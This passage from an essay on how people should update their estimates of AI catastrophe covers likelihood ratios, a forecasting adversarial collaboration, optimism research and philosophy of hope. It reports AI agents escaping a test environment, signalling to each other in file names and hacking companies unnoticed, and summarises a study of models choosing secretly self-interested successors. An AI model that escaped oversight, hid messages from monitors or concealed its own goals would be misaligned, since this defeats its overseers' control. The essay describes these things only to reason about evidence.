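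People also shouldn't keep a bad estimate just to be consistent. If the old figure was wrong, Carlsmith recommends saying "oops" and changing it at once.

Some people object to using single probabilities here. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness. If one side of a die certainly has a star and three others might, one could say only that the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Someone who answers with a range like this can't be held exactly to the rule about averages, but she can still say what news would raise the lower figure and what would reduce the upper one.

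### Ten good signs and ten bad

Suppose that over a year a woman hears twenty independent pieces of news about AI, ten good and ten bad, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 in its own direction. If she starts with 50% credence in a good outcome, she should end with 50%. But she finds a small flaw in each piece of bad news and counts it at 1.2 instead of 2. She therefore ends up putting the odds of a good outcome at (2 ÷ 1.2)¹⁰, or about 165 to 1, which is a credence of over 99%.

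She hasn't ignored any of the bad news, and each time she could explain why it was weaker than it looked. Even if she had counted each bad sign at 1.8, a difference hardly anyone would notice, she would have reached 74%.

A pessimist who reads the same twenty items, and counts each good one at 1.2, will finish more than 99% sure of catastrophe. The two agreed completely a year ago, before any of this news arrived. Each can now cite ten real events to support their view, and will probably think the other has stopped paying attention.

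Sometimes people adopt the bias as a policy. In 2018, Carlsmith overheard a worried person say, "I will accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort." This breaks the rule about averages, because if an alarming test result would raise someone's estimate of the risk, a reassuring result from the same test has to lower it.

This lets people check themselves before the news comes. Suppose an optimist gives AI an 80% chance of turning out well. She thinks outside auditors are 90% likely to succeed in the test where they look for aims deliberately hidden in a company's models, and she says success would raise her estimate to 85%. Failure should then lower it to 35%, because 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 35 = 80. If she says failure would lower it only to 75%, success should raise it only to 80.6%, so the five-point rise she planned is about nine times what the good news justifies.

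The same arithmetic applies to a pessimist who is 80% sure of catastrophe. If he thinks the auditors are 90% likely to fail, and would raise his estimate to 85% if they did, he must be prepared to lower it to 35% if they succeed.

No news can move someone who is completely certain, because odds of zero stay zero whatever the likelihood ratio. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, wrote that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lies in the people who control the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also allows no chance of survival. All three were presumably being emphatic, but finding out how they would respond to evidence requires first asking them for a probability.

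### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what would change people's minds about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were concerned about AI. Most of the concerned group were safety researchers or generalists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

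The two groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they tried to summarise each other's views and to think of events that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse so deep that the population or the world economy stayed tiny for a million years. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants.

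The groups seemed to understand each other, since each could list the other's main arguments fairly accurately. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out the one that group had put first, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own list began with the claim that extinction requires many things to go wrong, so each group was starting from the chain of steps that favoured its conclusion.

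Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%. So several pessimists became more hopeful when they heard good news, as people with reasons for their beliefs should. But events outside the project changed their estimates more than the sceptics' arguments did.

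The participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that might change someone's mind by 2030, and the groups made forecasts about the most promising ones. This table gives the median answers for some of them. For comparison, the sceptics began at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: AI risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: AI risk if it happens |
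|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AIs kill large numbers of people in two separate events, more in the second | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
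| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

Both groups passed the simplest version of the test, because they could name events that would change their views. The sceptics wanted demonstrations. A theoretical solution to alignment would have made no difference to them, but it would have mattered more to the concerned group than anything else in the table. Evidence that either group considered excellent could therefore leave the other unmoved.

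Of the events due by 2030, the most informative for each group was a change of mind among people like themselves. This may be reasonable, because if the best forecasters someone knows all became more worried, they would probably have learned something. But those forecasters might say they are waiting for their colleagues too. So a person who says she would follow her peers should also say what she thinks would persuade the first of them.

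Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer to one of the best questions, about the independent testers, would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Answers to some popular questions, such as whether AI would speed up American economic growth or whether the government would require tests before release, had no value for the median person in either group. Someone whose optimism rises and falls with the growth figures could ask herself why they affect it.

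One reason for the small effects is that the sceptics expected everything to take much longer. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. A sceptic who relies on slow progress should take note when progress is fast. In 2022, for instance, superforecasters predicted that an AI would win Mathematical Olympiad gold in 2035, ten years later than it did. That one error doesn't refute a forecast of 2450, but it should bring the date closer. A sceptic who relies on the difficulty of killing every human has less reason to change their mind.

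Another reader of the institute's summary thought the result counted against the concerned group. He wrote that an argument that fails to persuade people selected for good forecasting is probably not good enough to overcome the poor record of long, complicated arguments about the future. The criticism is partly fair, though the sceptics' arguments persuaded hardly anyone either. Eleven volunteers on each side are also too few to show much about how optimists and pessimists in general respond to argument. The team later published its findings in a journal paper, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

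### The news of 2026

People had a lot of news to respond to in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found ways to communicate, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and tools. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems. According to Singal, OpenAI noticed none of this until Hugging Face told it.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated the attack and found that the agents had passed messages to one another in file names. One agent had told another to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". OpenAI restricted what METR could examine, so the truth may be better or worse than what METR found. More reports of hacking by AI agents followed, most about OpenAI's models. In September OpenAI shelved the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

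An example with invented figures shows how far the July attack should have moved someone. Suppose a woman had a p(doom) of 20% at the start of the year. She thought an incident like this had a 60% chance of happening during 2026 if AI was heading for catastrophe, and a 30% chance if it was not. The attack then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and her p(doom) should rise to 33%. If the year had passed without any such incident, it should have fallen to 12.5%. She had given the incident a 36% chance overall, and the average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, equals her original 20% (0.36 × 33.3 + 0.64 × 12.5 = 20).

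Anyone who became more worried in July should therefore have been growing slightly less worried during the quiet months before it. If a pessimist says the attack confirmed his fears, it is fair to ask whether he became more hopeful in the spring. An optimist who says the attack didn't change her view is justified only if she had thought it about equally likely whether her optimism was right or wrong. She might argue that the agents were pursuing a task people had given them, that nobody died, and that early failures are normal in engineering. That would be a good answer if she had said before July that she expected agents to break into other companies.

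Later incidents should usually have had less effect, because a second report of agents escaping and hacking a company is less surprising once people know it can happen. Repeated coverage of one incident adds no further evidence. If the woman at 20% hears about the July attack from five friends and doubles her odds each time, she will reach 89% instead of the 33% she would reach by doubling them once. News of an AI disaster also travels faster than news of a model that worked safely, so a person who only reads what her friends send her will need to correct for this.

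OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence in both directions. OpenAI had built a model that it did not consider safe to release, which is a bad sign. It also gave up a planned release, which is a good sign, at least for anyone who had expected it to give in to commercial pressure. If each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in its own direction, they cancel out. An optimist who mentions only the restraint, or a pessimist who mentions only the defect, is leaving out half the evidence.

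Even a disaster might lower the risk from AI if it frightened people into acting. The concerned group of forecasters in the adversarial collaboration gave conflicting answers about this. When they had ten minutes to consider a pair of increasingly deadly AI incidents, their median estimate of existential risk was 37% if the incidents happened and 23% if they did not. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, it was 17% if the incidents happened and again about 23% if they did not. Perhaps with more time they thought about how governments would respond. It would be unwise to rely on either figure, but the reversal shows that people can't always tell at first whether a piece of news should raise or lower their estimate of the risk.

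### Evidence or audience

Several leaders in the field changed what they said during these events. They could have been responding to the evidence, but public alarm was growing at the same time, and sounding relaxed may have begun to count against them.

| Person | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | January 2026: stopping or substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable" | September 2026: developers must improve their models more slowly |
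| Sam Altman | May 2023: signs a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Summer 2026: says OpenAI helped to word a letter asking for ways to "deliberately pace" AI development. September 2026: says OpenAI would be unwise to list its shares this year, mainly because of growing concern about safety |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2025: a published list puts his p(doom) at 10–20% | September 2026: says 10% within a decade is not unreasonable. Autumn 2026: warns that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act |

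Amodei, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, also signed the 2023 statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. None of them can have started worrying because of the public mood in 2026. Amodei and Altman mainly changed their position on slowing down.

The order of events counts slightly in Amodei's favour. He signed the July letter about pacing AI six weeks before Coxon's resignation brought the subject to a mass audience, so he had started to change his position before most of the public did. But he also had a smaller audience to consider, his own employees, many of whom were signing.

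An audience's attitude can also be evidence, because whether a slowdown is tenable depends largely on whether other people would go along with it. If Amodei had learned that rival companies and voters were more willing than he thought, he would have had a good reason to change his mind about whether a slowdown was tenable, even without learning anything new about the technology. Likewise, bad news about cooperation should move him back a little. China has since rejected his call, according to an article that Shapira links to.

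Altman's remark about the share listing is harder to interpret. Growing concern about safety reflects the attitudes of investors and the public as well as the models themselves, and a careful executive would respond to it whatever he privately believed.

Hinton's probability has hardly changed, while his warnings have become more urgent. This may be consistent, because if the past year went roughly as he expected, he had no reason to revise the figure, but there is now less time to act. A listener who heard only the warnings might think he had seen something new and alarming, and wrongly raise her own estimate.

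The change of tone was more striking at Meta, whose leaders had spent years dismissing talk of extinction. Alexandr Wang, who joined in 2025 and is now its chief AI officer, wrote in autumn 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. He also said he strongly believed a good future was possible, but that the whole industry would probably have to change course to reach it. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, quoted by Common Dreams, agreed with much of the post but noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down. A warning that commits the speaker to nothing is easy to give, and a wish to sound responsible would explain it as well as real alarm would.

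It may soon be possible to tell the difference in Wang's case. Common Dreams says he was implicitly reacting to a mathematician at Anthropic who believed that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Nobody had verified the proof. If it turns out to be wrong, Wang will have less evidence for his statement, but the public will probably be as worried as before. Someone following the evidence would then say superintelligence seemed a little further away.

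Politicians mostly answer to voters, so their statements tell us more about public opinion than about AI. On a podcast with Shapira, the author Robert Wright said that the industry and the Trump administration were both "feeling the heat". His example was a US government investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, which he expected to help Republican candidates and then come to nothing. He could be wrong, and a pessimist who shares his view should decide now how much more hopeful she would be if the investigation led to strict rules.

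Some optimists have shifted their views too. Pinker made his concession about the companies' recklessness while arguing against pessimists, when it would have been easier to leave it out.

### Measuring one-sided updating

Public statements can suggest that someone is updating unfairly, but they rarely settle the question, because an observer doesn't know what the speaker expected. In a study, researchers could ask people what they expected.

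*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* partly does this. It covers a March 2026 event at Harvard where Nate Soares summarised the case that superintelligence would kill everyone, and a physicist then questioned him and raised objections. Audience members estimated the risk before and after. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and the rest stayed in the same range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

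Those who knew little about the subject rose by about 12 points on average, and those who knew a great deal by about 3. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down. Sensible people would respond roughly this way, because an argument should have less effect on someone who has already taken it into account. But we can't tell from the study whether anybody was updating unfairly, since nobody in it heard an equally strong case for optimism. Soares was also one of the two authors, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him.

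A better study would recruit optimists and pessimists and show them real but little-known results from AI research, such as how many hidden aims a team of auditors found. Before seeing each result, participants would estimate how likely a good result was, and what their p(doom) would be after a good result and after a bad one. The researchers would check that these answers fit the rule about averages, then reveal the result and ask participants for their p(doom) again.

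Suppose an optimist who puts the chance of a bad outcome from AI at 20% said beforehand that a bad result would move her to 30% and a good one to 15%. If she moves to 15% after good results but only to 22% after bad ones, she is discounting bad news by her own standard. A pessimist who moves all the way after bad results and hardly at all after good ones is discounting good news in the same way.

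This design uses each person's earlier answers in place of the true rate used in the laboratory work on good and bad news. The researchers should compare changes in odds instead of changes in percentage points, because someone at 2% has little room to move down. They should also include some results about a subject that participants don't care about, such as the price of batteries, because a person who underreacts to all news may just be cautious. They should commit to their method of analysis in advance.

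A participant could still protect her favourite belief by saying beforehand that no result would change her confidence much. The researchers would not catch her updating unfairly, but they would have her statement that the evidence hardly matters to her, and they could ask what she bases her confidence on instead. Anyone can try a rough version of this exercise by writing down, before the next big test or audit, what they will think if it goes well and what they will think if it goes badly.

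## Asking whether hope helps to bring the outcome about

Someone may find that no test result would much change her confidence. She might still defend it by saying that confident people try harder and cooperate more readily, so her confidence makes a good outcome more likely. If she is right, the belief could be worth having even where the evidence does not support it.

The classic version of this defence is the American philosopher William James's reply to Clifford in his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*. James argued that people have two duties, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these can conflict. Someone who believes nothing makes no errors but misses every truth. James compared Clifford to a general who keeps his soldiers out of battle so that none of them gets hurt. He thought that a person who waits for proof because she dreads being fooled is also acting on a passion,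 and he saw no evidence that "dupery through hope is so much worse than dupery through fear".

He did not think that people may believe whatever they like. He defended believing ahead of the evidence only when the intellect cannot settle the question and the choice meets three conditions:

- It is live, meaning that both possibilities seem real to the person choosing.
- It is forced, meaning that she cannot avoid it. A choice between taking an umbrella and going out without one is not forced, because she can stay at home.
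- It is momentous. James's example is an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole, which she will probably never receive again.

Whether AI will turn out well is a momentous question, and for many people a live one, but nobody is forced to answer it yes or no. A person can give a good outcome a 60% probability and act on that, an option James hardly considers. Governments do face forced choices about whether to restrict AI, but they can make them without being sure how AI will turn out.

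### The passengers on the train

James's second argument is that some facts depend on people believing in them. A man who assumes a stranger will like him behaves more warmly, so the stranger is more likely to like him. A few robbers can loot a whole train because they can count on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If each passenger believed the others would resist too, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains.

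Suppose each of 40 passengers will stand up if she expects at least ten others to. Whether they all expect everyone to stand or all expect everyone to stay seated, they will turn out to be right, so a passenger can't tell which expectation is correct by studying how strong or brave the others are. But one hopeful passenger among 39 fearful ones will stand alone, so her optimism helps only if the others share it.

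Belief usually influences the result without deciding it. Suppose AI companies agree to slow down, and the chance that they keep the agreement is 10% plus 0.8 times their shared credence that they will. If they all believe the chance is 90%, the real chance is 82% (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9). If they all believe it is 10%, the real chance is 18%. Their confidence makes a large difference, but the confident companies are still 8 percentage points too optimistic, and the gloomy ones are 8 points too pessimistic. Their credence matches the real chance only at 50%.

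Now suppose the question is whether a certain training method will produce a safe AI, and the researchers' confidence counts for only 0.05 instead of 0.8. If they are 90% confident, the real chance is 14.5%. Their confidence helps a little, but it is far too high.

James himself said that facts of nature do not depend on us, and that we should stay sceptical about them when no choice is forced. The behaviour of a finished AI system is mostly a fact of this kind. If training has given it a tendency to seize power, the engineers' confidence won't remove that tendency. Their attitude could have mattered earlier, when they were deciding how hard to look for such tendencies.

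### Trust between rivals

The mathematician Haggstrom (2024), in *On optimism and pessimism*, similarly distinguishes two kinds of pessimism about AI: doubt that people can solve the technical problem of alignment, and doubt that they can agree not to build an AI that might kill everyone. He thinks the second kind can be self-fulfilling, because a company or country that expects its rivals to race has less reason to hold back. Despair about alignment could also discourage researchers, but he expects this to do much less harm, because the problem is useful and interesting enough that people will keep working on it.

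That may be true of people who already work on alignment. A student choosing a career, or a donor choosing a cause, could be more easily discouraged. Either might also stay away because they think the problem is easy and doesn't need them. People are probably most likely to contribute if they believe that the danger is serious and that more help would reduce it, which both optimists and pessimists can believe.

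Haggstrom also asks which error is worse. Too much optimism may lead people to press ahead with unsafe technology, while too much pessimism may lead them to give up, though being too cautious is less obviously catastrophic. He used to think that Yudkowsky should have sounded less certain in public, to avoid demoralising other researchers. He changed his mind because of a chart by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. It ranks how hard alignment might be, from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine and the Apollo programme in between. Different levels of difficulty call for different work, so people need experts to say how hard they really think the problem is. Haggstrom finds Yudkowsky overconfident, but he fears that an expert who hid his pessimism might help lead a developer to release an AI that only looked safe in the laboratory.

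He worries most about too much optimism about alignment combined with too much pessimism about cooperation. He finds this combination in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a report in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, urged the United States to race towards AGI and dismissed the idea that China might hold back unless a clearly superior America forced it to. Someone who expects alignment to succeed and cooperation to fail has two reasons to build quickly. A general appeal for hope would therefore do little good, since more hope about cooperation would slow this person down but more hope about alignment would speed them up.

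Trust can also be a mistake. A government that holds back while its rival secretly continues is in the position of the lone passenger. But rivals can reduce how much they need to trust each other. A company can promise to pause if the others do, and let inspectors check, without first believing that the others will.

### What positive illusions do

James had no experiments to support his claims about confidence, but psychologists have since done many. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, reviewed research on three "positive illusions": an inflated view of oneself, an exaggerated sense of control, and unrealistic optimism about the future. They concluded that these illusions are normal and seem to help people be happy, care about others and work productively. For example, many women with breast cancer believed they could personally stop the cancer from returning, and those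 with such beliefs tended to be better adjusted.

Taylor and Brown acknowledged that the evidence linking illusions to good mood, social skill and intellectual work was sparse or mostly correlational, so some third factor might explain the link. They also warned that false optimism might stop people from preparing for a flood or an earthquake. One illusion might offset another, though, as when a man underestimates his risk of cancer but gives up smoking because he likes to feel in control. Some of their evidence for unrealistic optimism also came from the kind of comparison with other people that Harris and colleagues criticise.

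Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, called for a critical look at a widely accepted theory. Taylor and Brown replied in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* (1994), complaining that these critics had focused on a small part of the original article. They repeated that people do better creative work when they believe they are capable, even if they somewhat overrate themselves. The dispute continued for years. According to Taylor (2003), opponents saw self-flattery as little more than defensive neuroticism and associated it with worse mental health.

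The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti has tried to explain why the results conflict. *Costs and benefits of realism and optimism* (Bortolotti, 2015) found that realistic beliefs can serve people well and that wildly optimistic ones do considerable psychological harm. *Optimism, Agency, and Success* (Bortolotti, 2018) argues that how far optimism distorts people's beliefs matters less than how it affects their behaviour. Optimism helps people when it makes them feel able to reach a goal and keeps them working after setbacks, but harms them when it makes them feel invulnerable.

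She describes a study in which men who knew they had HIV were more optimistic about avoiding AIDS than men who knew they did not have the virus. The optimistic men also took better care of their health. Their beliefs could not change the virus itself, so any benefit presumably came from what they did. Couples who idealised each other had happier and longer-lasting relationships, and over time the partners became more like their idealised images, perhaps because people try to live up to what a partner thinks of them. People may also idealise a partner because the relationship is going well. In a study of students, those with an inflated view of their academic ability felt better at first but got no better grades. They gradually lost interest and self-esteem, and decided that grades did not matter much.

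An engineer who believes her team can make a system safe if it works hard enough has a reason to run more tests, while one who believes the system is already safe has a reason to run fewer. People would call both engineers optimists, but Bortolotti recommends only the first kind of belief.

Studies that compare optimists with other people cannot show that optimism causes success, because talented people have good reason to be optimistic. In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) therefore manipulated people's optimism. In some of their experiments, people took a practice test, received feedback designed to raise or lower their hopes, and then took a similar test. Other people predicted how much the feedback would matter. The more optimistic people persisted longer, but their performance improved less than the predictors had expected. Tenney and colleagues also cite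 an earlier experiment in which greater confidence led 64 students to attempt more word problems but not to get more right. The British Psychological Society, summarising the research, cautions that optimism may still help people with broader aims in life.

Alignment researchers need persistence because they may have to work for years without success. But persisting with a method that cannot work uses up time they could have spent on a better one. Also, in most of this research, the person who enjoyed the illusion bore most of the risk, whereas optimism about AI can put others at risk. In Clifford's example, the shipowner stopped worrying about his ship and probably slept better, but the emigrants aboard drowned.

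### Whether belief in doom fulfils itself

Amodei says belief in inevitable doom is self-fulfilling. This is plausible for people who think catastrophe is certain, because they have no reason to cooperate or look for a solution. It is much less plausible for someone who puts the risk at 50%, because that person has more reason to act than almost anybody. Fear of a disaster can also prevent it, by making governments and the public take the danger seriously.

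Belief in doom might also be self-fulfilling if language models pick up bad behaviour from what people write about AI. They would do so mainly in pretraining, when they learn to predict text.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. Each version learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text that the researchers had filtered with a list of terms to remove most documents about AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems faced dangerous choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

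The researchers then gave each version 4,174 questions with two possible answers. One question asked whether it would build a successor that shared its developers' goals or one that secretly kept its own. The artificial documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The remaining 1,503 came from textbook material that the documents did not cover. The table gives the share of misaligned answers:

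| Training text | Questions the added documents resembled | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The stories about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even on questions that didn't resemble them. The stories about badly behaved AI had a small effect on similar questions and none on the others. A model that answered at random would also score 50%, so it would be an exaggeration to say that these stories made the model malicious. Removing most text about AI helped, but the filter also removed neutral and hopeful discussion, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the removal of pessimistic text.

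After Tice and colleagues gave the models safety training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still gave misaligned answers 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version that had learned from good examples. Surprisingly, the version that had learned from bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model has seen examples of it early. But bad examples that they added late in pretraining had a more lasting effect.

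These were small models, and the researchers trained each version only once. In the tests, the models chose between two written answers, which is very different from working for hours with access to real computers. The later training was simpler than what leading companies use, so nobody knows whether the effect would last through their training. The versions with good examples also scored slightly lower on general tests of ability, by 2 to 4 percentage points.

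*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) says that writing about future superintelligence dwells even more on misalignment, which might affect how a more advanced model predicts its own behaviour. But the paper adds that most real examples in the training text are of well-behaved chatbots. It predicts that, if progress is gradual, evidence about existing systems will matter more to the next ones than old forecasts will.

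All this gives developers a reason to choose their training text carefully, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to lower their p(doom). Models learn from documents, whatever the writers believed. An optimist who writes a novel about murderous robots adds more alarming text than a pessimist who keeps his fears to himself. People also don't need to stop discussing the danger. Adding helpful documents worked better than removing text about AI, and many of those documents described an AI that considered doing something harmful and decided against it.

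### Complacency and alarm

The usual objection to hope is that it makes people complacent. The Brains Blog's *Optimism ignorance or hope* gives an example from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. At the end of January 2020, leading epidemiologists said the virus could infect 40–70% of the world's population. In February, people in many European countries put their own risk of infection at about 1%. Wishful thinking may not explain the whole gap, because some people may have been thinking only of the next few weeks or may not have heard the forecasts. Whatever the cause, people who thought their risk was 1% had little reason to prepare.

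Marcus argues that people who warned that AGI was near undermined their own aim of slowing AI down. He says they gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He thinks this contributed to a dispute in which Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for drones that operate without human control. Pete Hegseth, who runs the American military, then made a deal with OpenAI. Marcus also fears that people will ignore the warnings when real AGI arrives.

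He may be partly right, but he doesn't show how fast the race would have gone without the warnings. Companies had their own reasons to promote their products, and investors had reasons to believe them. He blames the damage on the claim that AI would soon transform the world, but many optimists make that claim too. A promise to cure most diseases within ten years probably attracts more money than a prediction that everyone will die. Even if the warnings did speed up the race, that would be a reason to word them differently, but it wouldn't make them false.

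### When a wrong number does harm

A mistaken belief does practical harm only if it changes what someone does. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and would certainly prevent a loss of $100. It is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 1%. An optimist who puts the risk at 5% expects to lose $5 without the precaution, and a pessimist who puts it at 50% expects to lose $50. Both should take the precaution, even if they still disagree about the risk.

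Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 2%, but wishful thinking lowers a woman's estimate to 0.5%. She decides against the precaution, saving 1 and accepting an expected loss of 2. Her estimate was off by only 1.5 percentage points, but that was enough to change her decision. If wishful thinking had lowered it from 40% to 10%, she would have been off by 30 points and still have been right to take the precaution, as she would have done.

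Fear can do harm in the same way. If it raises a person's estimate from 0.5% to 2%, she accepts a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. That mistake leaves her 0.5 worse off, while the wishful one left her 1 worse off, so in this example it is better to be too pessimistic than too hopeful. But this depends on how much is lost by taking the precaution. If the precaution were a long pause that caused a loss of 30 by delaying cures, it would be worth taking only if the probability were above 30%. A person whose fear had raised her estimate from 5% to 50% would then accept a loss of 30 to avoid an expected loss of 5.

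The threshold also rises if the precaution is unreliable. A precaution that costs 1 and prevents the loss only one time in ten is worth taking only when the risk exceeds 10%, so the optimist at 5% should refuse it and the pessimist at 50% should accept it. Before arguing about the size of the risk, they could check whether their decision depends on it.

### Justifying an effort

In *What is unrealistic optimism?*, Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic (2017) argue that unrealistic optimism consists of beliefs, not merely hopes or desires, and that these beliefs are irrational because the evidence does not justify them. On this view, a useful belief can still be irrational.

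People can often get the benefit of hope without believing that success is likely. Suppose a good outcome is worth 100, and a research project that uses resources worth 1 would raise the probability of that outcome by 2 percentage points. The project's expected benefit is 2, so it makes sense whether someone thinks the chance of a good outcome is 20% or 80%. People do need an accurate estimate of how much their project helps, because someone who exaggerates this may keep working on it when she ought to try something else.

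A defender of James could reply that this asks too much of people, and that many would give up if they thought they had only a 20% chance. Participants in Tenney and colleagues' experiments suggested a compromise. After reading about people such as Jane, who had put money into a new business with a 65% chance of success, they recommended more optimism when she needed motivation to work hard than when she was making decisions that depended on her chances.

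AI development would be hard to divide up like this, because developers repeatedly have to decide whether to continue, release a model or stop. A company could instead separate the roles, letting its engineers be as hopeful as they like while people who don't share their hopes decide whether the model is safe to release.

In some cases, like the train, confidence does change the odds. A passenger who learns that the others trust one another has evidence that they will stand, so she should raise her estimate of the odds. Her wish that they would stand is a good reason to start talking to them, but it isn't evidence that they will.

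## What hoping well requires

Suppose two passengers on William James's train both hope that everyone will get through the robbery. One starts persuading the others to resist, while the other shuts his eyes and waits for the police. Most people would say that the first passenger hopes better, though both want the same thing and may think it equally likely. Philosophers have tried to explain the difference, and their explanations suggest what to look for in how people who are hopeful about AI behave.

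### A desire and a possibility

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), the recent debate starts from a "standard account" of hope. On this account, hoping for something is simply wanting it and believing it possible, even if it is very unlikely.

By this standard, almost everyone in the AI dispute is hopeful. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that he and Soares dream of "wonderful transhumanist futures" and would see it as a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own.

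Critics of the standard account think it leaves something out. Milona's *Finding Hope* retells a case from the philosopher Ariel Meirav in which a man excitedly shows his wife a lottery ticket. She wants the money as much as he does and agrees that the chance is one in 100,000, but only he is hopeful. In another case, from Adrienne Martin's book *How We Hope* (2014), two people with terminal cancer join a drug trial that gives each less than a 1% chance of a cure. Alan dwells on the poor odds and says he joined mainly to help future patients, while Bess says the bare possibility keeps her going.

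Milona thinks the standard account needs only one change: the belief must influence the desire. A diner who wants pie and assumes there is plenty isn't yet hoping for it. When she hears that the restaurant often runs out, she begins to hope, and tries to catch the waiter's eye. Someone in despair may also want something and believe it is possible, but the belief no longer affects what he does or notices. If Milona is right, a researcher who says that AI could still go well, but never looks for anything that would make this likelier, may have given up hope without realising it.

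### Acting as if it will work

Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, argues that hope in its fuller form works like precaution. People who hire a builder often hear that they should plan for a $110,000 bill if he quotes $100,000. They don't have to believe the higher figure. They set their own belief aside and budget for furniture as though the higher figure were right, even when the news about costs is good.

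Hope does the same thing in the other direction. A person who thinks her chances are poor may lose heart and stop trying, so she acts as if success were likely. This need not raise her chances above what they were to begin with. Pettit says many people find a 10% chance so depressing that they make it worse, and hope lets them give success "the 10 percent chance it really has". It also keeps them steady when their estimates rise and fall with each piece of news. He calls this "cognitive resolve".

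Pettit distinguishes hope from optimism, which he describes as a perhaps unconscious habit of forming beliefs. He thinks a hopeful person is not deceiving herself, because she knows what she is doing and can admit it. She may even ask a friend not to take her through the evidence against her, because she knows her hope might not survive it.

Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually describe themselves as acting as if their chances were better. They think their actual chances are good enough to justify trying. Milona adds that resolving to pursue a hope is different from having one. A woman who has long hoped to perform on Broadway may decide for her family's sake to stop trying, yet go on hoping just as much. Both objections seem right about what "hope" means. But people certainly do what Pettit describes, whatever it should be called, so it still matters whether doing it is wise.

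### When the doubts have to come back

If Clifford's shipowner had followed Pettit's account of hope, he would have admitted that the ship might sink, resolved to act as if it were sound, and asked the shipwright not to tell him the details. The emigrants would still have drowned, even though he had not deceived himself.

In most of Pettit's examples, such as patients with serious diseases, the person hoping puts nobody else at risk. His comparison of hope with precaution is also weaker when a mistake is dangerous. A homeowner who plans for $110,000 and pays $100,000 has lost very little, but a shipowner who sends out a rotten ship as if it were sound may lose everyone on board.

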